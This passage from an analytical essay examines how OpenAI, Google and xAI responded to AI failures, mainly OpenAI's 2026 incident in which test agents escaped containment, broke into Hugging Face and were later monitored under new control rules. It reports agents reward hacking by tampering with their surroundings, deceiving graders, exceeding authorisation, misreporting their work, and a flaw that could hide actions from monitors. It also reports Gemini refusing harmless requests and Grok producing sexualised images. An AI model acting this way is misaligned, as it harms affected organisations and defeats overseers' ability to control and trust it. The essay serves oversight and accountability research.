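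OpenAI has explained the causes differently to the public and in court. It publicly admitted that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, but in court it blamed the way Adam Raine had used ChatGPT. Lawyers have to defend their client, so the court statement is weaker evidence of what the company believes than the public one.

OpenAI's private record is less flattering than its public one. The company publicly describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that ChatGPT should help users thrive. In his Code Orange message, Turley treated the safer chatbot's failure to connect with users as an urgent problem. The attached goal was a number of daily users, and the reporters' account doesn't mention how healthy their use should be. Employees described these documents to journalists, so other parts of the memo might give a different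 impression. Still, Turley sent the message only two months after GPT-5's release, while OpenAI was defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit.

GPT-5's cooler manner made OpenAI somewhat less popular, which the company accepted at first, but it began to reverse course once it saw how much users minded. It has been slower to relax its rules on erotica than Altman suggested in October 2025. In May and August 2026, it described a safeguard meant to keep graphic erotic content from users. That restraint probably costs money, although concern about regulators could explain it as easily as concern about attachment.

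OpenAI does worst on decision rights. When it reported the declines, it did not say who had approved the launches or what score would have stopped them. A published limit would have tied its hands in Fearon's sense, because anyone could have seen when OpenAI exceeded it. Without one, the people who approve launches can always decide that a decline is small, uncertain or outweighed by something else. Each of those judgements may have been reasonable. But OpenAI made its May 2025 promise because its decision-makers had judged a warning too weak to act on, and the promise was supposed to change how they treated the next warning.

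In 2026, OpenAI adopted stricter rules for a different kind of danger. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before most employees could use it. Reuters reported that September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI was therefore able to hold back a product because of how it behaved. With chatbots and vulnerable users, it revised its view of how much harm a model could do and built better tests to detect that harm, but it still launched a model after those tests gave a bad result.

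## How did Google and xAI respond when their chatbots failed?

Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running through its worst weeks, and OpenAI launched models that had scored worse on some of its own safety tests. The responses of Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, help show whether developers generally behave this way. Google switched off a faulty feature of its Gemini chatbot for six months, a bigger sacrifice than Microsoft made over Bing. xAI repaired its chatbot Grok after two scandals in mid-2025, then had a more serious one at the end of the year.

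### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. When users asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope, Gemini sometimes drew women or people of colour, and it declined some requests for pictures of white people. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Gemini's written answers also caused offence, for example by equating Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Conservatives accused Google of bias against white people. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

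Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. A request for a picture of a person walking a dog doesn't specify what the person looks like. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Raghavan identified two errors. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

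Raghavan blamed Google's own tuning and thanked users for their feedback, so he does well on the test of stated cause. But he didn't explain why nobody had noticed the problem before launch, though a tester who asked for pictures of a few historical figures would probably have seen it. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never embarrass Google again.

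Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further in a memo to staff on 27 February, calling the responses "completely unacceptable" and promising "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are standardised tests, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. He also wrote that giving people helpful, accurate and unbiased information had to be Google's approach in all its products, including new AI ones.

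The memo is weaker evidence of Google's beliefs than most internal messages would be, because Pichai must have expected a note to the whole staff to leak. NPR (2024) had seen it within a day. Pichai didn't say who could stop a launch under the improved process.

In late August, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a new model called Imagen 3. The feature was at first available only in English and only to paying users. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and run red-teaming exercises, and that Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Free users still couldn't generate pictures of people in October, more than seven months after the pause, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024).

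### Accuracy, politics or testing?

Google's statements support three different accounts of what it had learned. Raghavan presented the pause as a way to improve accuracy. Pichai's memo begins with the offence and bias that had put the company in political trouble, but the remedies he lists are mostly about testing and launches.

The political account explains the length of the pause best. A picture of a Black Viking is unlikely to injure anyone. Google withdrew only the feature that had brought accusations of prejudice, even though Raghavan warned in the same post that Gemini would go on making factual mistakes. If Google had become more worried about inaccuracy in general, it would have had reason to restrict much more than pictures.

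Google may also have needed the six months. It had to teach the model when to vary people's appearance and when not to, which is harder than blocking a list of words, and it also replaced the underlying model. The gradual return could also mean that Google had lost confidence in its tests and wanted to try the feature on fewer people first. Albergotti thought the fault was technical and fixable, but he saw the episode as a sign of how fast competition in generative AI had forced Google to move. If he was right, better evaluation sets would fix only part of the problem.

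### The failure of AI Overviews

Raghavan had advised anyone who wanted reliable information to use Google Search, which ran on separate systems. In mid-May, eleven weeks after Pichai's memo, Google released AI Overviews, which are language-model summaries at the top of the search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing overviews that recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, or that gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat.

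At the end of May, Google explained in a post, *AI Overviews*, where the answers about rocks and glue had come from. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google said it had since made more than a dozen technical improvements, including detecting nonsensical questions, using less satire and limiting its use of forum posts that could mislead people.

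Google also said it had tested the feature extensively before launch, with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a share of real searches. So it had done the kind of testing that Pichai promised, but didn't catch the failures. A launch process can include every planned test and still miss a fault if nobody asks the questions that expose it.

Both failures also came from relying on an assumption that usually holds. Google tuned Gemini on the assumption that a picture should show a range of people, which is true of most requests but not all. AI Overviews relied on web pages that rank highly in search, most of which are serious, though some are jokes. Typical queries are a poor test for this sort of fault because the assumption holds for them. The broad lesson of February was to look for cases where the assumption fails, and anyone who had learned that and knew the web would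 have thought of satire.

In Google's defence, eleven weeks is a short time to change how a large company launches products, and different teams may have built the two features. The errors were probably rare too. Google said that its own tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure is less relevant because it covers content such as harmful or obscene material, and an overview can be badly wrong without being either.

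Google was less willing to accept blame this time. It complained that people had faked screenshots, which was true in some cases, and had run searches that seemed designed to produce errors. It also wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Microsoft's executives had said something very similar about Bing.

Google kept AI Overviews running and restricted only the searches that produced bad answers. Search is Google's main business, and Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* noted that the company was already preparing to put advertisements in the overviews. Pausing Gemini's pictures of people a few months earlier had been a real sacrifice, but those pictures were worth far less to Google. It did not make a similar sacrifice with AI Overviews, even though bad advice can hurt people in a way that an inaccurate picture of a Viking can't. Google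 seems to have applied the lesson about testing to Search as a set of procedures, without becoming noticeably more reluctant to launch.

### Grok in May 2025

Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network that xAI also owns. On 14 May 2025 it began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever they had asked. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player.

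xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, as Gizmodo reported. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its rules. The company did not name the person responsible. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

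xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, users discovered that Grok's instructions protected Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder also found a gap in xAI's new remedy of publishing the prompt. Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction, which suggests that the company could influence them in other ways that the prompt would not reveal. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked the company to disclose those too.

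### Grok in July 2025

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. PolitiFact reports that over that weekend the company changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) notes that such claims were supposed to be substantiated.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. Users also got it to write violent rape stories. By that afternoon it had apparently stopped posting text replies publicly. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Neither X nor xAI replied to NPR's questions.

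xAI apologised that Saturday for "horrific behavior". The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its explanation that an update had been active for 16 hours, during which "deprecated code" made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. In plainer terms, an old instruction had got into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. The company said the underlying model was not at fault. It removed the code, overhauled the system and again promised to publish the prompt, according to JNS.

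The apology quoted some of the old instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, checked them against the prompts xAI had published since May and found that this one had never appeared there. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating this. The May remedy of publishing the prompts had therefore failed to disclose an instruction important enough to be part of xAI's explanation.

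Even if xAI had published everything, outsiders would have had only hours to spot the danger. The other instruction, about politically incorrect claims, was public. It had presumably also passed whatever review xAI set up in May, so xAI either didn't test how Grok would respond to it or tested it and approved it.

The July failure did xAI very little harm. The company was due to release a new version of Grok the day after the posts, and within the week it was selling the strongest version for $300 a month.

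### Sexualised images

In late December 2025 people on X began asking Grok to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, and it did so. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a research group, analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81 per cent showed people presenting as women, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a rough figure because a Google model estimated the ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse over the whole episode.

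This time, X attributed the problem to users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from X's safety account warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those users were certainly to blame, but xAI had also decided how Grok would respond to their requests.

Ofcom, the British regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, as the law requires. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of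 2026 and began its own investigation, which was still open in December 2026.

Large platforms must send the European Union a yearly assessment of the dangers their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the reports and internal documents are representative, the company did not expect such a failure or keep enough staff to prevent one, even after the incidents in May and July.

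By October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had introduced further restrictions. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the company stopped people in Britain from making, viewing or sharing pornography in the separate Grok app. Reuters had earlier found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. Ofcom said that month that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. X had also closed a gap, discovered by Ofcom, that let accounts with no proof of age see pornography.

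A restriction that applies only in one country, while its regulator is investigating, is a good example of what Levy called structural adjustment. If the company had come to think the material was harmful, it would have had the same reason to restrict it elsewhere. It has had less choice since December 2026, when the European Union banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Outrage over Grok prompted the ban, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

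### What a second failure shows

| Failure | Cause xAI or X gave | Remedy | Time to next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok shields Musk and Trump | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Removed the instruction | About three months |
| May 2025: "white genocide" replies | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Published prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring | Eight weeks |
| July 2025: antisemitic posts | Old instructions in an update | Removed the code, overhauled the system, promised to publish the new prompt | Between five and six months |
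| Turn of 2026: sexualised images | Users who asked for them | Threatened users, later added restrictions | Reuters found that such images continued |

Whether two failures are of the same kind depends on how they are described, and the fairest way is to describe them by what the remedy was meant to fix. Grok's posts in May and July were about different subjects, but in both cases Grok had received an instruction that xAI later disowned. In May xAI set out to control and publish Grok's instructions, so the July failure counts as a repeat. The sexualised images don't, because nothing xAI promised in May or July concerned images.

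A repeat of the same kind of failure is stronger evidence that a developer's beliefs didn't change than a different kind of failure is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the first failure changed the developer's beliefs. Suppose also that the same kind of failure would recur with probability 0.15 if those beliefs had changed and 0.45 if they had not. A repeat then lowers the observer's estimate to about 0.13. A different kind of failure is nearly as likely either way, say 0.40 if beliefs had changed and 0.50 if they had not, because even a worried developer can't foresee everything. It lowers the estimate only to about 0.26. It does show that the developer didn't transfer the lesson of the first failure, but people often fail to transfer lessons they have sincerely learned.

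A second failure is weaker evidence that a company's beliefs have not changed when it comes soon after the first. xAI had eight weeks to build a review process, and a company can be alarmed and still do the work badly. If this raises the chance of a second failure despite changed beliefs from 0.15 to 0.30, the estimated probability that xAI changed its beliefs falls only to 0.22. The July failure still suggests that xAI's beliefs had not changed, because the company was also rewriting Grok's political instructions at the time, which is when a worried company would have been most careful.

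The absence of a repeat failure can also be misleading. Gemini could not produce another historically inaccurate picture of a Viking while Google had turned off images of people, and afterwards only paying users could request one. Grok answers millions of people in public, so its faults have many more chances to appear.

### Did xAI want something different?

Another possible interpretation of xAI's record is that the company did not fail to learn from its incidents, because they gave it no reason to change its goals. Musk has long wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and a company with that aim will accept some offensive output as a consequence.

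Evidence suggests that xAI steered Grok deliberately. According to The Decoder, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its system prompt and found that xAI had systematically pushed its answers to the right. In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about right-wing violence and promised to fix it. Within weeks, xAI added the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Vergnolle similarly argues that, in the case of the images, xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed and edginess.

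But a preference for fewer restrictions does not explain xAI's whole record. The February instruction restricted criticism of Musk and Trump, and in May somebody made Grok push a topic that users had not raised. If individuals acted on their own, as xAI says, these incidents are weak evidence of the company's goals. Otherwise, its goal looks more like agreement with Musk than freedom from restrictions. xAI also deleted Grok's July posts praising Hitler and called them horrific, so its limits, though loose, did exclude such praise.

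A company with that goal would still need to control its own chatbot. xAI could have kept its politics and tested each new instruction on a few thousand ordinary posts before using it in public. That would have been simple learning and required few resources. Google made much the same mistake with the opposite politics. Both companies tried to correct a bias, Google by tuning Gemini and xAI by instructing Grok, and neither found out in time how far the correction would go. Google then spent six months on better tests for the feature that had failed. xAI's values may explain which way Grok leaned, but not why the company had so little idea of what its instructions would do.

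## Did the agent break-ins of 2026 change what developers believe about risk?

The failures described so far concerned what a chatbot wrote or drew. In 2026, agents from more than one developer got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI then twice stopped training its most capable models and shelved a new version of its flagship model. Stopping work costs a company much more than an apology, so these decisions could reveal a lot about what it believes. But OpenAI also launched a major new model about six weeks after it discovered its part in the worst break-in.

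### The warnings before July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they got online anyway, exchanged messages on an improvised board and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

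Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to one of the security tests and recognised that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after that service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired it and restarted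 the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders who handled the July crash either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant, although other employees had identified it more than a week earlier. Simon's question of who in an organisation has a piece of knowledge applies directly here.

The advice of 27 June is also good evidence of what OpenAI believed before the break-in, because it was not meant for the public. The staff who gave it knew that agents were doing something nobody had intended, and they seem to have considered the problem tolerable while the test ran.

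OpenAI's public position was similar. On 20 July, the day it traced the break-in to its own agents, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that some employees had been using for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests did not cover, so the company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", meaning releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong. Lee and Scott had drawn the same conclusion from Tay and Sydney at Microsoft.

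### How the explanation grew

At first, OpenAI explained the agents' conduct more than its own. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that, according to the company, the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This was probably true, but it didn't explain why the company had failed to notice for so long.

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the incident a "warning shot". CyberScoop reported that the company now considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as of security.

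OpenAI traced part of the problem to its own training. Some agents had learned to cheat on training tasks, sometimes by tampering with the systems around them, and had received high scores for it. The company found that this cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

It had also given the agents tasks that may have been impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the security test. Those problems were only 22 per cent of the total but made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

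(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI rewarded its agents for persistence, and many kept trying increasingly drastic methods when they should have given up.

OpenAI publicly admitted that it had been wrong about where the danger was. It already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it had concentrated these monitors on the work it considered riskiest, mainly employees' use of its best models and its most advanced training runs. They did not cover the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its improved monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

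This is the fullest account of a failure by any developer so far, though OpenAI was less frank in some parts than in others. It wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could" instead of "should".

OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and they published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the break-in but not the observations in May, the advice of 27 June or the repairs of early July. METR and Redwood could therefore study how the agents behaved much more closely than how the company had reacted to them. The public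 knows about the earlier warnings because OpenAI chose to describe them.

### The first pause

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its models' code during training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

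OpenAI said in its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or products for customers. The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's posts and its list of releases.

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or held back | Restarted or released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Service that ran code in training | |
| By 18 August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
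| 28 August | Some small experimental runs, still on hold | The largest run |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | |
| 22 September | | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 1 October | | Training, without live internet access |
| 7 October | | GPT-6 for ChatGPT users worldwide |
| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra |

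The two pauses together took up 25 of the 120 days between the discovery of the break-in and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The first pause is weak evidence of changed beliefs. On 19 July agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Any company would shut down computers that an intruder controlled, whatever it thought about the long-term dangers of AI, and would want to find the security holes before switching them back on. The long delay to the largest run is somewhat stronger evidence, because it continued after smaller runs had resumed. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of how its models behaved before going on.

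A second reason for caution, unrelated to Hugging Face, emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that Astra, its next flagship, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyber attacks under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow down in this case, and suggests that no leading laboratory had made such a commitment over cyber attacks before. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

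In Fearon's terms, OpenAI tied its own hands with a rule in 2023, and it deserves credit for following that rule when doing so became inconvenient. But a delay required by a three-year-old rule isn't evidence that the company learned something in July. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for its August measures, and outsiders can't tell how long it would have delayed because of either one alone.

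The pause was costly, though it is hard to say how costly. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much work it monitored. If that work accounted for half of the computing power its models used, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

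OpenAI's executives did not speak as if they had decided to go slowly. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Someone alarmed by what AI agents did can conclude that the more careful companies should stay ahead. Knopf would recognise two inferences from the same facts, one favouring restraint and the other speed.

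### The launch of Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, restricting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and adding monitors that could halt a customer's task if the model exceeded its permissions.

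OpenAI based its confidence partly on a test it had built from the July break-in. The test gave models the hardest of the security problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none. Two days later, in *GPT-6 Astra*, the company described what appears to be the same test but gave GPT-5.6 Sol's figure as 48 per cent, without explaining the difference.

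Zero is an impressive result, but it does not rule out rare failures. A model that attacked in 3 per cent of trials would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attacks in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI had also spent the summer training its models against the kind of behaviour the test measured. Like the low sycophancy score it had reported for GPT-5, the result shows that the company can reduce a fault once it knows what to look for, but it is weaker evidence about faults nobody has looked for.

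The mood at the launch was not cautious. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The company has long aimed to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI could have learned from the July incident and still launched Astra quickly. If it believed Astra was safer than the models already in use, it could have expected the release to reduce total risk. It had also delayed parts of the work for several weeks and tightened access. But OpenAI ended the delay when it judged its own safeguards sufficient, and it had misjudged those safeguards in July.

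### The same warning in September

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the launch, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, OpenAI had also faced reports that agents gathering data from US federal government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

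By the standard used earlier for Grok, this was the same kind of failure again. In August OpenAI had promised controls that would keep its riskier work off the internet even if one part of the system failed, and in September a model got onto the internet. The company then had teams of its own agents attack its defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that these agents had found ways to escape, move between systems and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. So the defences it had strengthened over the summer still had serious weaknesses.

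OpenAI's detection had improved much more than its containment. In July, the agents had been online for 11 days before an alarm led anyone to act. In September, monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI's decision to halt training is better evidence of changed beliefs than how quickly it detected the problem. On 27 June its staff knew that agents were using an internal service in unintended ways, but they let a single test continue. In September, when one model gained limited access to the internet, the company halted all training of its most capable models, including the large run it had waited weeks to restart. The two warnings were broadly similar, and a company that had only improved its detection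 would have had less reason to respond to them in opposite ways.

However, OpenAI could have stopped training to prevent a second scandal, even if its beliefs about the danger had not changed and it thought the model itself was fairly harmless. After July, it knew that another break-in would bring terrible publicity, and it was seeking money from investors. The pause was also short, and customers would hardly have noticed it, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the pause began.

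When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had cut its most advanced training off from the live internet altogether, and the restriction was still in force in mid-November. It creates continuing work for the company, which has to build and maintain an imitation of the internet to train models that will later work online. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to get past the incident, it could have patched the error and gone back to its old arrangement.

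### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This is the clearest case in the record of a developer giving up a nearly finished product because of how it behaved. Nobody had broken into anything, and the model hadn't embarrassed OpenAI in public, because the public had never used it. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches over behaviour problems, and here it did so with its most valuable product line.

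OpenAI gave up less than the name of the model suggests. It released GPT-6.1 Sol at almost the same time and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra, at a fifth of the price. Many customers who would have paid for the new Astra could use Sol instead, and the original GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later.

The fault was also a commercial problem, because a business that hands its accounts to an agent doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. A company interested only in sales might have held back the same model. Safety and quality overlap more for agents than they did for ChatGPT in April 2025, when users liked the dangerous version. It was therefore easier for OpenAI to keep its promise with an agent than with a chatbot, and the shelving doesn't show that it would hold back a model that customers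 loved.

GPT-6.2 Astra may carry greater risks than the model it replaced. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cyber security, and that it was the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The company had become more willing to delay a model's release until it behaved acceptably, but it had not decided that models this capable should not be released.

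### Safety cases

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power prepare them. Unlike an ordinary checklist, a safety case requires the people who want to go ahead to argue that doing so is safe, and it lets others challenge that argument.

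OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. This was a large change from June, when a test could continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. The requirement would also apply much earlier than release.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the documents should cover. Developers should check training tasks for faults and penalise models that cheat. They should try to break their own containment, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor runs live, with alarms that can pause a run. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. The automated graders that score a model in training should not see its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions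 there.

Several of these recommendations closely match causes of the July break-in. But the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not how developers use and sell the finished models. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that it was still working on a framework. A developer can always claim to be working towards a goal like that. It would be much harder to evade a rule that specified what evidence was required, who would judge it and what result would stop a run.

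By November OpenAI had gone further. It wrote that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needed a safety review before it could move from research to employee use, and from there to release. It did not publish the safety cases, so outsiders can't judge the arguments or tell whether anyone has rejected a case.

### Who can stop a run

The new rules for alarms are more specific. If OpenAI's monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, its safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default of 27 June, when a responder needed a reason to stop a run rather than to let it continue. Mowshowitz had wanted the same reversal for launches after the sycophantic update.

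OpenAI also made the decision easier to carry out. IT Home reports that in November the company announced Control Room, which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command. Research teams do not have to build their own off switches, which removes the risk that a team forgets to.

The rule depends on monitors that mostly read what a model writes about its own reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found this reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. In its review of the July incident, the company found that the agents' reasoning had been very open about attempts to deceive the automated graders, though future models may be less open.

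A researcher on call can now stop an experiment, but top leadership still approves releases. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who could stop work after a misalignment incident and who could approve resuming it. It has not published their names or positions, or what evidence they would need.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

Reports of developers' private views offer some evidence that their beliefs changed. An anonymous source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the laboratories think about building stronger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In the same article, Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought. Both remarks are weak evidence, because Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI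 and the anonymous source may have wanted the company to look thoughtful.

OpenAI's own disclosures fit what Shipper described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that after July the company reviewed its agents' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to search for further embarrassments, though it might have feared worse trouble if somebody else found them first.

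In October, METR and Redwood provided evidence that was closer to independent. They had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Most of OpenAI's new caution depends on the monitors, so a 15-minute alarm and a 30-minute rule won't help if agents can avoid them.

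### Did the lesson reach the chatbots?

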